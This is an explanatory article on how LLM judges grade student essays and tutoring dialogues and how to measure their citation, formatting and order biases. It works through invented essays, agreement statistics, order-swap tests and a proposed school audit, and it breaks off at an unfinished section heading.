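# Authority, beauty and position biases in language models that judge student essays and tutoring

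## How do language models judge essays and tutoring?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. An LLM judge is an LLM used to score a text or to choose between texts. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), LLM judges are appealing because expert assessment is thorough but slow and expensive, while earlier automatic measures were cheap but mostly counted overlapping words.

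In Singapore, geography teachers can use Markly, an AI tool from the education ministry that comments on essays and can also grade them. Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, describes a teacher who first marked three to five scripts in detail so that the tool could pick up his style. He leaves the grading feature off, and teachers review the tool's comments before students see them. Use is larger in England, where one assessment company had put nearly half a million pieces of student writing through a mix of human and LLM judges by February 2026, according to No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026).

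Researchers also use LLM judges to rank teaching software. *PsyScore* (2026) presents a system that writes feedback on essays, and uses GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro to choose between that feedback and the output of rival systems. Benchmarks for AI tutors work similarly.

### What a judge receives and returns

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the many set-ups with one scheme. The judge receives a mode of evaluation (scoring one text or comparing several), the criteria, the text to be judged and sometimes a reference such as a model answer. It returns a result, often with an explanation and advice for improvement. For a school essay, the criteria are usually a rubric, which sets out what a marker must assess and the score levels to apply. The model receives all its inputs as a single text, the prompt, so the student's words appear alongside the instructions. The model also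 generates the explanation, which can be plausible even when the mark is wrong.

Take two invented essays by 13-year-olds, Ines and Callum, on the question "Should our school start an hour later?" Ines writes:

> School should start an hour later. Most of my class takes the 7.10 bus, so we get up at six, and in the first lesson half of us are too tired to answer questions. Some parents say they must leave for work before nine. That is a real problem, but the library could open at eight for their children. Then the rest of us could sleep and still get a full day of lessons.

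Callum writes:

> School should start an hour later because sleep is very important. Everybody needs sleep and teenagers need it most of all. If pupils sleep more they will be happier and they will get better marks in every subject. Some people disagree with this, but they are wrong, because being tired is bad for you. A later start would be good for pupils and teachers and it would make the whole school a better place.

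Both essays take the same side in 74 words, without citing sources or using headings. Suppose the rubric gives 1 to 6 marks for a clear position, supported reasons and a fair answer to an objection, and experienced teachers give Ines a 4 and Callum a 3. Ines describes an actual morning and suggests a solution to the parents' difficulty, while Callum mostly repeats that sleep is good and dismisses the objection.

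A judge of tutoring reads a conversation rather than an essay. *AITutor-EvalKit* (Naeem, Maurya et al., 2025) uses MRBench, a collection of 491 mathematics dialogues in which the student has just made a mistake or shown confusion. Each dialogue comes with seven replies from LLM tutors and one or two from human tutors. The judge rates each reply on four points: whether it tells the student that there is a mistake, whether it shows where the mistake is, how good its guidance is, and whether it makes the next step clear. The ratings are "yes", "to some extent" and "no", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0 and average into a score for each tutor. Human annotators have labelled the same replies, so anyone can check a judge's ratings against theirs. The labels don't measure whether the student went on to learn anything.

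### One mark, or a choice between two

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one text at a time on a scale, usually against a rubric. Gu and colleagues list scales ranging from 1–3 to 0–100. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two texts shown together. Some prompts also allow a tie, and some split ties into "both good" and "both bad".

The two methods can give different results, even with the same judge. As Li and colleagues point out, a judge can give one text a 5 and another a 4, then fail to prefer the higher-scoring text when it sees both. It can also prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z.

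*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces the use of comparison in education to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work of 1927. In schools, it takes the form of comparative judgement, in which teachers look at two pieces of writing at a time and decide which is better, without giving marks. Many of these decisions are then combined into a ranking or scale. A harsh teacher and a generous one may give Ines a 3 and a 5, yet both can agree that her essay is better than Callum's. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* makes this point but adds that when exam boards assign scripts to markers at random, they could easily correct ordinary marks for harshness too, though they do not routinely do so.

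A statistical model then turns the choices into a scale. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each essay a single number θ for its strength. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) applies it to LLM choices between research papers in this form:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

If two essays are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning. A one-unit gap in strength gives the stronger essay a 73% chance, and a two-unit gap gives it 88%. The software searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. The model assumes that an essay has the same strength wherever it appears in the prompt, and an order effect would violate that assumption.

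The Bradley–Terry model is useful when judges see only some of the pairs. With 70,000 essays there are about 2.4 billion possible pairs, so nobody compares them all, and a simple count of wins would overrate an essay that happened to be compared with weak ones. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* reports that Liusie and colleagues (2024) found win counts and Bradley–Terry scores performed almost identically when every comparison was available. With a subset, Bradley–Terry did slightly but consistently better.

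No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* explains why the company switched its LLM judges from marking single essays to comparing pairs. A model that marked essays one at a time made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus. Comparing pairs worked much better, and the company now recommends that schools leave 90% of the judging to AI and 10% to teachers. In an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 UK secondary schools, teachers made 133,983 decisions, and the LLM judges agreed with 83% of them. For an earlier trial, Schools Week reported 81% agreement between AI and teachers, compared with 87% among teachers in the previous assessment of that age group. These percentages depend heavily on which pairs are judged, because two excellent judges will often disagree about essays of nearly equal quality but almost never about a very good essay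 and a very poor one.

A comparative scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every θ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so someone still has to decide where a pass begins. The scale is also harder to explain. The exam board AQA's *Comparative Judgement* notes that students may struggle to appeal when nobody can say what the judges based their decisions on. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports some striking results in favour of pairwise comparison but concludes that, as currently used, it suits leaderboards better than exams.

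### Agreement with human markers

The simplest check on a pointwise judge is exact agreement, the share of texts to which judge and human give the same mark. It can flatter a judge badly. Suppose a teacher and an LLM judge each sort 100 essays into pass and fail:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: pass | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Teacher: fail | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

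They agree on 80 essays. But a judge that passed everybody without reading a word would also agree with this teacher 80 times. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck. With p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_0 - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here each marker passes 80% of the essays, so by chance both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. That makes pₑ 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so the judge that passes everybody would get 0. When nearly all texts deserve the same mark, kappa can be low even though the markers seldom differ. *Exposía* (2026), a study of student research proposals and peer reviews, reports an agreement figure without the chance correction for that reason.

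Plain kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 6. Quadratically weighted kappa (QWK), the standard measure in automated essay scoring, weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores, so a gap of three marks counts nine times as much as a gap of one. It equals 1 − D₀/Dₑ, where D₀ is the average squared gap between the two markers and Dₑ is the average squared gap expected after randomly shuffling one marker's scores. Researchers usually compare a judge's kappa or QWK with the same figure for two human markers, as *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does with its expert annotators.

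New Zealand's literacy exam shows how much these numbers can differ. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment Report* (2026) describes the exam's automated scorer as a DeBERTa model, a smaller kind of language model that learns from marked scripts, with LLM safeguards around it. It is not an LLM judge in the sense above, but agreement is calculated the same way for any marker. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, compared its scores with those of human markers on about 32,000 responses, chosen to include difficult cases. Machine and human gave the same total score, from 0 to 16, only 40% of the time, yet QWK was 0.87. Most of the differences were a single point. The machine's average was lower than the human average in all four tasks, by 0.29 points overall.

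That lean is small, but a judge can have a much bigger one and still get a high QWK. Suppose human marks have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a judge gives every essay exactly one mark less than the human did. Exact agreement would be zero. Correlation would be 1, because it measures only whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. QWK would be 0.82, which many people would call good.

Real LLM judges show such offsets. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models each mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Meta's Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. The two models' marks correlated almost equally with the human marks (0.50 and 0.53). With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human marks but failed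 on those from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harsher judges.

A language model's average mark can match the human average even when it marks weak essays too high and strong essays too low. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays. When GPT-4o was given only the essay and the rubric, its average was statistically indistinguishable from the human average of 66. But across both models and four ways of prompting, an essay with a human mark of 50 got about 16 points more than that, and an essay with a human mark of 80 got about 13 points less. Some of this would happen with any second marker, because each essay had only one human mark, and an unusually low or high mark is partly due to chance. Sunkavalli tested for that using essays that each had two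 independent human marks. The shift towards the middle remained in two of four essay sets, disappeared in a third and reversed in the fourth, so it looks real but depends on the task.

### Noise, severity and bias

The remedy for a wrong mark depends on its cause. One cause is noise, or random inconsistency. A model that judges Ines's essay three times with the same prompt may return 4, 3 and 4. Averaging several runs reduces this noise.

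Severity is a marker's tendency to give lower scores than a reference marker across all texts. A severe judge gives Ines a 3 and Callum a 2. Averaging repeated runs doesn't correct severity; in Sunkavalli's data, it made the marks stable but not accurate. Comparing the judge's marks with human marks on the same essays can reveal how much lower the judge's are, and adding that difference back corrects the average. Severity hardly matters in a pairwise comparison, since the judge still ranks Ines above Callum.

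Citation, formatting and order biases depend on a feature of the text or its place in the prompt. Suppose Callum adds "as a Harvard study proved" to his second sentence, though no such study exists, and his mark rises from 3 to 5. Ines's mark stays at 4, and Callum now wins the pairwise comparison too. More runs would produce the same inflated 5, and correcting for severity would shift both marks by the same amount, leaving Callum ahead.

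This kind of error is also the hardest to see in ordinary data. Sunkavalli found that about 8% of the variation in the Brazilian marks came from repeated runs, 17% from differences in severity between judges, and 14% from judges disagreeing about particular essays. A bias that only some models have would be part of that 14%, but one that all twelve share would look like a difference in quality between the essays rather than a disagreement between judges.

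## When is a preference for citations, formatting or order a bias?

A judge that raises Callum's mark after he adds a citation may be biased, or it may be applying the rubric correctly. Which it is depends on what the mark should measure. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, put the distinction into a formula. In simplified form, a judge's verdict J depends on three things:

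$$J = f(Q, Z, C)$$

Q is how well the texts do the task, Z is any feature of the texts that is irrelevant to the task, and C is the surrounding context, such as a line in the prompt claiming that 90% of people prefer the second text. A fair judge would respond only to Q. A judge is biased if changes in Z or C systematically shift its verdicts while Q stays fixed, so random variation between repeated runs doesn't count as bias. Zhou and colleagues also distinguish bias from error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has misjudged Q, and a more capable model might get it right.

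### What the three names mean

Authority bias is crediting a text for its citations or claimed expertise, regardless of how much support they provide. Beauty bias is crediting formatting or visual polish that the task does not ask the judge to reward. Position bias is favouring a text because of its place in the prompt. It can also affect the grading of a single essay, if the judge favours whichever score the prompt lists first.

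Later papers trace authority bias and beauty bias to a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, cite it for both names, alongside another paper from the same year. *Belief in Authority* (2026) says the Chen study added fake references to paired answers, and objects that such inserted cues are unrealistic. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that human and LLM judges were both susceptible. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, describe beauty bias as being swayed by formatting, while Gu and colleagues describe it as a preference for visually appealing text, such as text with emojis, whether or not the content is valid. Research on position bias in LLM judges dates back to at least 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported it together with a preference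 for long answers.

Papers label these biases differently. Some call Zhou and colleagues' beauty bias "formatting bias", and others include it in "style bias". Gu and colleagues put citations under "concreteness bias", along with numbers and technical terms, whereas Zhou and colleagues treat concreteness and authority as separate biases. A result for concreteness may therefore not be much evidence about citations. Ye and colleagues tested twelve biases, including authority and position but not beauty.

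### What the mark should measure

Most tests of these biases use questions with a right answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired plain correct answers with wrong ones that had fabricated citations, or with wrong maths answers laid out in equations and headed steps. A judge that picks the wrong answer has failed under any rubric that values truth. Bias is harder to identify in essay grading, because an argument about school hours has no correct answer and adding a source can change the essay's quality. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether their findings apply to subjective tasks.

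Assessment researchers faced this problem long before LLMs. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick discussed construct-irrelevant variance, which is the part of the differences in scores that comes from something other than the construct, the knowledge or skill a test is meant to measure. It can make a test unfairly hard, as when a test of subject knowledge demands too much reading skill, or unfairly easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Callum's invented Harvard study would be an example of the second kind if it raised his mark.

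Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". He gave the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but which American teaching standards treated as part of a broader ability called mathematical power. He also warned of the opposite fault, construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out something it should measure. A judge that ignored every citation would be free of authority bias, but it would leave out part of what it should measure wherever the rubric rewards evidence.

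The same behaviour can therefore be right in one test and wrong in another. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) studied an LLM-based scorer for a situational judgement test, which asks students how they would handle a difficult situation at work or in their studies. Spelling, grammar and organisation do not count towards the score. When Walsh and Ivan corrupted 30% of the characters in the answers, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98 on a scale of 1 to 5. Such a small drop is a strength in this test but would be a serious fault in a writing exam.

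Order is a simpler case because no rubric rewards an essay for coming first. Tapwal and colleagues propose a standard called cue invariance, under which a judge's ranking and explanation should both stay the same when cues outside the evidence change. An evaluator can apply this standard to order without reading the rubric, but must decide whether a citation is part of the evidence before applying it to citations.

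Even with a clear rubric, a judge may reward something else. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which LLM judges often relied on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt.

### Six hard cases

Ines starts with a 4 and Callum with a 3, under the same rubric as before: a clear position, supported reasons and a fair answer to an objection.

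Suppose Ines adds a real, relevant study in which pupils slept longer after their school moved its start time, and she reports the result correctly. Her reasons had been based on one class and one bus, and the study extends them to other schools. A fair judge could raise her mark to a 5 because her reasons are better supported. Most of the credit should go to the finding, and a little to the reference, which lets a reader check the claim.

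Callum writes that teenagers need sleep most of all and cites a real book about sleep in old age. The book doesn't support his sentence, so his mark should stay at 3. If the rubric also rewarded well-chosen evidence, he might lose credit for the citation. This case is a particularly clean test of authority bias when the mismatch is visible on the page, because the judge doesn't need to look anything up.

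**An invented source.** "As a Harvard study proved" gives no author, date or finding, so it adds no support even if the study exists, and Callum's fair mark is still 3. A judge without a library or search engine often cannot tell a full invented reference, with a plausible author and a fitting result, from a real one, and a teacher with thirty scripts to mark may not check. Giving credit for such a reference could be an honest error about Q. It is authority bias if the judge would credit any reference, including one that plainly didn't fit. Ye and colleagues describe an LLM judge that openly favoured answers with citations even when the citations were fake.

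A judge can also mistake a real source for an invented one. A model may never have encountered a genuine survey by a local newspaper, so not recognising a source is weak evidence that the student made it up. The rubric should state whether markers check sources. If they don't, a fair judge can mark the reasoning in the essay and flag a doubtful reference for the teacher.

Ines's essay has 74 words and needs no headings. Adding the headings "My view" and "An objection" should leave her mark at 4, because the rubric for her essay has no criterion for organisation. In a 1,500-word report whose rubric rewards clear organisation, headings deserve credit if they help a reader find each part, but not if the paragraphs under them are jumbled.

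**Decorative bold text.** Callum puts "very important" and "happier" in bold. The bold doesn't improve his argument or help readers find their way through the essay, so his mark should stay at 3, even if the rubric had a criterion for organisation.

How a judge rates mathematical notation in a tutor's reply should depend on the student. Suppose an eight-year-old adds ½ and ¼ and gets 2/6. One tutor replies with the general rule, a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/bd, and another asks how many quarters make a half. Under the rubric for the tutoring dialogues described earlier, judges rate how good the guidance is and whether the next step is clear. A fair judge should rate the first reply lower on both, because the child probably can't use the formula. For an engineering student who had forgotten the rule, the formula might be the better reply.

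### Length, halo effects and self-preference

An added citation also makes an essay longer, so a higher mark might come from length bias, a preference for longer texts whatever their quality. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to another copy of the essay helps separate the effect of the citation from that of length. Walsh and Ivan tried several kinds of padding and found that its content affected their scorer's marks more than its length did. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer on average but left the mean score almost unchanged, and pasting in a second copy of the whole answer lowered it. Adding a single rehearsed sentence about acting in a respectful and non-judgemental way raised the mean from 3.11 to 3.28.

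A halo effect occurs when a judge's overall impression of an essay influences its scores on separate criteria. If Callum's Harvard study raises only his mark for supported reasons, authority bias is enough to explain the change. If his mark for answering the objection also rises, even though he still just tells his opponents that they are wrong, there is a halo effect as well. Chehbouni and colleagues report that LLM judges often mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, so a halo effect is plausible here.

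Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own writing. Many papers call it self-enhancement bias, a term Li and colleagues trace to social psychology. Ye and colleagues measured it by comparing the score a model gave its own answers with the scores other models gave them. Alibaba's Qwen2 gave itself 7.64 on average, while the others gave it 6.58. For GPT-4-Turbo the two figures were 6.98 and 6.90, and ChatGPT scored itself lower than the others did.

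Self-preference is easy to confuse with beauty bias when a judge compares human and AI tutors. If the AI tutor uses bullet points and the judge is a related model, the judge might be favouring the layout or the familiar style. Giving the human tutor's reply the same layout would show how much of the preference comes from layout.

### Should a judge have to be better than a human marker?

Human markers have similar weaknesses. Bertram (2012), in *Evaluating students*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who used to mark all of one student's exam essays in a row and noticed that the marks he gave to each student's essays were strikingly similar. Kahneman attributed this to the halo effect.

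Human graders also respond to appearance, generally giving neatly written papers higher grades than untidy ones, regardless of content. Graham, Harris and Hebert, in *It Is More Than Just the Message*, combined earlier studies and found that legibility affected scores more than spelling, grammar or word-processing did. However, tidier essays do not always score higher. Powers and Farnum (1997), in *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, found a slight advantage for handwritten essays over word-processed ones. Examiners can also respond to features that the mark scheme leaves out. *Do assessors pay attention to appropriate features of student work* cites research on A-levels, the English school-leaving exams, in which the consistency of the work within a script influenced grading decisions even though the guidance did not mention it.

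Order affects human marking too, but in a different way. *Marking consistency over time*, from the exam board AQA, describes a 1997 study by Spear that found a contrast effect, in which markers were harsher on weak work just after seeing good work and kinder to good work just after seeing weak work. This effect cannot arise when a model receives each essay in a fresh prompt, because it has no previous script to compare it with. Position bias comes from the arrangement inside the prompt. The closest human counterpart is a teacher who compares two scripts side by side and tends to favour the one on the left or the one on the right.

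There is a good case for using human markers as the standard, because a school choosing between a teacher and a model needs to know which is fairer, and no perfect marker is available. Ye and colleagues accept that absolute objectivity is out of reach and aim to reduce bias to an acceptable level.

But matching the average teacher is too low a standard for some faults. Teachers' quirks differ, so they partly cancel out when several teachers judge the same work. One model can repeat the same bias across hundreds of thousands of scripts, and once a student discovers that fake references raise marks, everybody can use them. High agreement with teachers would not expose a bias they share with the model, such as overrating citations, because the shared bias itself raises agreement. Chehbouni and colleagues make the broader point that human judgements may be a poor benchmark.

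Order bias should be close to zero, because no rubric justifies preferring an essay for its position, and software can judge the same pair again with the essays swapped. For citations and formatting, the fairest comparison is with trained markers who apply the same rubric to the same edited essays. Their marks show how much error a school already tolerates, but whether an edit deserves credit still depends on the rubric.

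## How can these biases be measured?

If Callum adds his Harvard study and the judge then picks his essay instead of Ines's, the citation is only one possible cause. The judge may give different verdicts on this pair from one run to the next, or it may have picked Callum's essay because it is now longer. A good test has to separate these explanations.

### Judge, judge again, judge the edited version

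Ye and colleagues' CALM framework uses three judgements of each pair of answers. The judge first picks the better answer, giving a verdict y. It then judges the same prompt again, giving y_rand, and a version in which one answer has been edited, giving ŷ. To test authority bias, they had another LLM invent a plausible book as a source for an answer, following a template with a random surname, initial and year. Such edits must preserve the answer's meaning and correctness but be large enough that a biased judge could react to them.

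Over a test set of N pairs, the robustness rate (RR) and the consistency rate (CR) are

$$\text{RR} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \hat{y} = y}{N}, \qquad \text{CR} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } y_{\text{rand}} = y}{N}$$

RR is the share of verdicts that survive the edit, and CR is the share that survive a plain repeat.

RR means little without CR, because some verdicts change even when the input doesn't. Ye and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in a model's output. GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts after fake citations were added and 85.6% when nothing changed, so at most the gap of one percentage point suggests an effect of the citations. The gap is approximate because they report one consistency rate for the whole dataset but used only 150 pairs from it for the citation test.

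How much a judge's verdicts vary when the same comparison is repeated depends on the judge and the texts. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats seven political science studies with model judges, reports the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated requests. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 pairs of good answers. On average, 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the majority verdict for that pair. Some of this disagreement may come from the order of the answers, which varied at random between runs. A majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation but did not remove it.

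A high consistency rate is not evidence of fairness either. A judge that always picked the first text would score a perfect 1. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a real judge that had near-perfect repeatability and one of the largest order biases in the study.

The robustness rate (RR) also measures only whether a verdict changed, not in which direction. If a judge picks Ines in 70% of runs, two runs of the unchanged prompt agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, which is the consistency rate (CR). If a fake citation in Callum's essay cuts Ines's share to 40%, runs before and after the edit agree 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46% of the time. The gap between CR and RR is only 12 points, although Ines's share fell by 30. If the citation is in Ines's essay instead and raises her share to 90%, the RR is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. This is higher than the CR, so the judge would look more stable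 than if it ignored citations.

In general, if p is Ines's share before the edit and q her share after it, the expected gap for that pair is

$$\mathrm{CR} - \mathrm{RR} = (p - q)(2p - 1)$$

When p is 50%, the gap is zero however strong the effect. A zero gap therefore doesn't rule out an effect, though a nonzero gap is a reason to suspect one. The signed change, q − p, is more informative. It measures how much more or less often the judge picks a text once it carries the edit. With pointwise scoring, the equivalent is the average change in the mark.

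*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) applies this idea to judges that decide whether a passage is biased. It counts how often typing noise changed a verdict from "neutral" to "biased" and how often it did the reverse, then tests whether the two counts differ. If the noise only made the judge erratic in both directions, the counts should be roughly equal.

### Swap the order

To test for position bias, an evaluator shows the judge the same two texts in both orders. The flip rate, the share of pairs for which the preferred text changes, is the usual result, but it mixes order effects with noise. A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model shows how:

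$$P(\text{first text chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d+b)}}$$

Here d is the judge's assessment of how much better the first text is, and b is the order effect, which favours the first text when positive. Swapping the texts changes d to −d but leaves b unchanged. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use this model with a separate b for each judge, and trace the order term to Davidson and Beaver (1977).

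A deterministic judge picks the first text whenever d + b is above zero, where d is the first text's lead in quality and b is the order effect. If Ines is ahead of Callum by 1 and b is 1.5, the judge picks whoever comes first, because 1 + 1.5 and −1 + 1.5 are both positive. If Ines were ahead by 2, she would win in both orders. So swapping the order changes a deterministic judge's choice if and only if the quality gap is smaller than the order effect, ignoring the signs of both.

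A noisy judge flips even when b = 0. If it picks the better text with probability p in each order, it flips with probability 2p(1 − p). This table gives the figures for a few values of d and b:

| Quality gap | Order effect b | Picks first text both times | Picks second text both times | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| 1 | 1 | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 9% |
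| 3 | 1 | 12% | 2% | 13% |

A judge with no order effect flips on 39% of close pairs. That is three times the rate at which a judge with a substantial order effect flips on clearly unequal pairs. The flip rate alone would therefore wrongly rank the first judge as more position-biased.

An evaluator can use the direction of the flips to estimate b without knowing how good the essays are. Under the model, the probability of picking the text shown first both times, divided by the probability of picking the text shown second both times, is e²ᵇ, because the quality gap cancels out. The estimate of b is therefore half the natural logarithm of that ratio, provided that the noise in the two runs is independent and b is much the same for all pairs.

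*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, reports that on average they chose the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders for 4.2%. If one judge had produced those figures, b would be about 0.64, and that judge would pick the first of two equally good texts about 65% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned the other way in *BayesJudge* (2026), choosing the second text in both orders 794 times and the first text in both orders once.

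Similar flip rates don't always mean similar position bias. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the same model had flip rates of 8.8% and 8.5% in two studies, but it leaned towards the second statement in one study and had almost no lean in the other. An order effect measured on one question may therefore not apply to another.

Flip rates above 50% are easier to interpret than lower ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) considers a judge that picks its preferred text with the same probability, p, in either order. Such a judge's expected flip rate is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A higher rate needs another explanation, such as the judge favoring whichever text is in a given position. Below 50%, the flip rate alone can't show whether the flips come from noise or a mild order effect.

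The choice of pairs also matters. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a swap check on the output of two models of clearly different strength, and acknowledges that a consistent preference for quality could have hidden an order effect. A school that tests only excellent essays against very poor ones could miss an order effect for the same reason, so it should include many pairs that teachers consider nearly equal.

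The simplest way to measure position bias is to show the judge every pair in both orders, but other designs also work. Cai and colleagues prove a more general condition. For example, with a third pupil, Maya, the judge could see Ines's essay before Callum's, Callum's before Maya's, and Maya's before Ines's. Adding the log-odds of choosing the first essay in each comparison cancels the quality gaps and leaves 3b, three times the position bias. But if one anchor essay always comes first and every other essay always comes second, no amount of data can distinguish a preference for the first position from an unusually good anchor essay.

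In pointwise scoring, position bias is a tendency to favor score options because of where they appear in the rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a five-point rubric in ten balanced orderings, so that each score appears equally often in each position. A judge that ignores position should then choose each position about 20% of the time, regardless of the essays' quality. A chi-square test shows whether the actual counts differ from equal counts by more than chance would produce.

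### An audit for a school or university

None of these swap tests can detect authority or beauty bias. If a judge overrates citations, that preference is part of d and moves with the essay. An audit of citations and formatting therefore needs matched versions of the same essay, like these for Callum:

| Version | Purpose | Fair change in the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Original, judged repeatedly | Measures noise | None |
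| Neutral sentence added | Placebo for extra length | None |
| A relevant finding added, without a source | Measures the value of the finding | May rise |
| The same finding with a genuine reference | Measures the value of a real source | May rise a little more |
| The same finding with an invented reference | Tests credit for a source that does not exist | No higher than for the finding alone, if markers check sources |
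| A genuine reference that visibly does not fit | Tests credit for the mere presence of a source | None, or a fall |
| Bold text or headings added | Tests decoration | None, unless the rubric rewards it |
| Reference to the objection deleted | Tests whether the judge notices a real fault | A fall |

The neutral sentence should be as long as the material in the citation versions. The version that states the finding without its source makes it possible to separate credit for the finding from credit for the source.

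An audit should test invented and genuine references separately and make them look alike. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 references produced by ten models. The fabricated ones listed fewer authors, and a classifier could often identify them from the reference text alone. If an audit compares a real four-author article with an invented book by one author, it may measure the judge's reaction to the number of authors. Matching the references on number of authors, year, type of publication and length removes that explanation. Auditors must also check that each genuine reference exists and supports the sentence that cites it, and that no invented one happens to match a real work.

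Deleting the objection is a positive control. A judge that gave every essay a 4 would pass all the other tests with a perfect robustness rate, so an audit also has to show that the judge changes its score when it should. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) uses a more elaborate control, in which an LLM is told to make an essay worse on one rubric criterion and leave the others alone. For example, it adds grammar errors to one copy of a sentence, and spelling and punctuation errors to another. Walsh and Ivan tried a cruder control, pairing each answer with a question it was not written for. Teachers should read a sample of any LLM-made edits, because the LLM may also change things it was told to leave alone.

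The audit should make each edit in both strong and weak essays, because an essay that already has full marks can't gain from a fake reference, and a citation in the clear winner of a pairwise comparison rarely changes the result. Ye and colleagues found more bias in a dataset where the answers were closer in quality, and suggested that other influences have less effect when the quality gap is large. For pairwise tests, the audit should put the edit in the weaker essay of some pairs and the stronger essay of others, and show each pair in both orders. Yin and colleagues randomised the positions of right and wrong answers to keep order effects out of their citation and formatting results.

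How many essays are enough? Suppose the true effect of a citation varies between essays with a standard deviation τ, and noise gives the change measured from one run of each version a standard deviation σ. With n essays and r runs of each version, the standard error of the average effect is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nr}}$$

If τ is 0.6 marks and σ is 0.7, testing 20 essays with 50 runs each gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.27 marks. Testing 200 essays with 5 runs each narrows it to about ±0.09, with the same 1,000 runs of each version. Extra runs make the estimate more precise only for the essays tested, so a more precise estimate for the next class requires more essays. A reasonable first audit might use 60 strong and 60 weak essays, with eight versions of each essay and five runs per version, for a total of 4,800 judgements per judge. On the same assumptions,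 it would measure the effect of a citation to within about 0.12 marks overall and 0.17 marks in each group.

The analysis has to pair the versions of each essay. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares judges on the same examples with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two results differ. The same test can measure the effect of an edit, such as adding a citation. For example, in 200 pairs, the citation might move 24 verdicts towards the text that carries it and 8 away from it. If the citation made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The net shift is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 13. If 16 verdicts had moved each way, the robustness rate would be the same, but the net shift would be zero.

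An audit with many edits and several judges will also produce some seemingly strong results by chance. Yang and colleagues use the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. They also recommend recording how software reads the judge's output. In one of their experiments, the software counted an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. If A always came first in an audit, that rule alone could create a position bias.

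Trained teachers should mark a sample of the same versions for comparison, with no teacher seeing two versions of one essay. The school should also decide before the audit how large a shift would matter, perhaps a quarter of a mark. An interval from −0.5 to +0.5 includes zero but is too wide to rule out a shift of that size.

An audit applies only to the version of the model it tested. Sunkavalli found that an upgrade within one model family could shift scores by up to 13% of the scale. Re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts in that study. A school can re-mark its anchor essays in the same way, including a few of the edited versions to detect changes in bias as well as severity.

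### Estimating several biases at once

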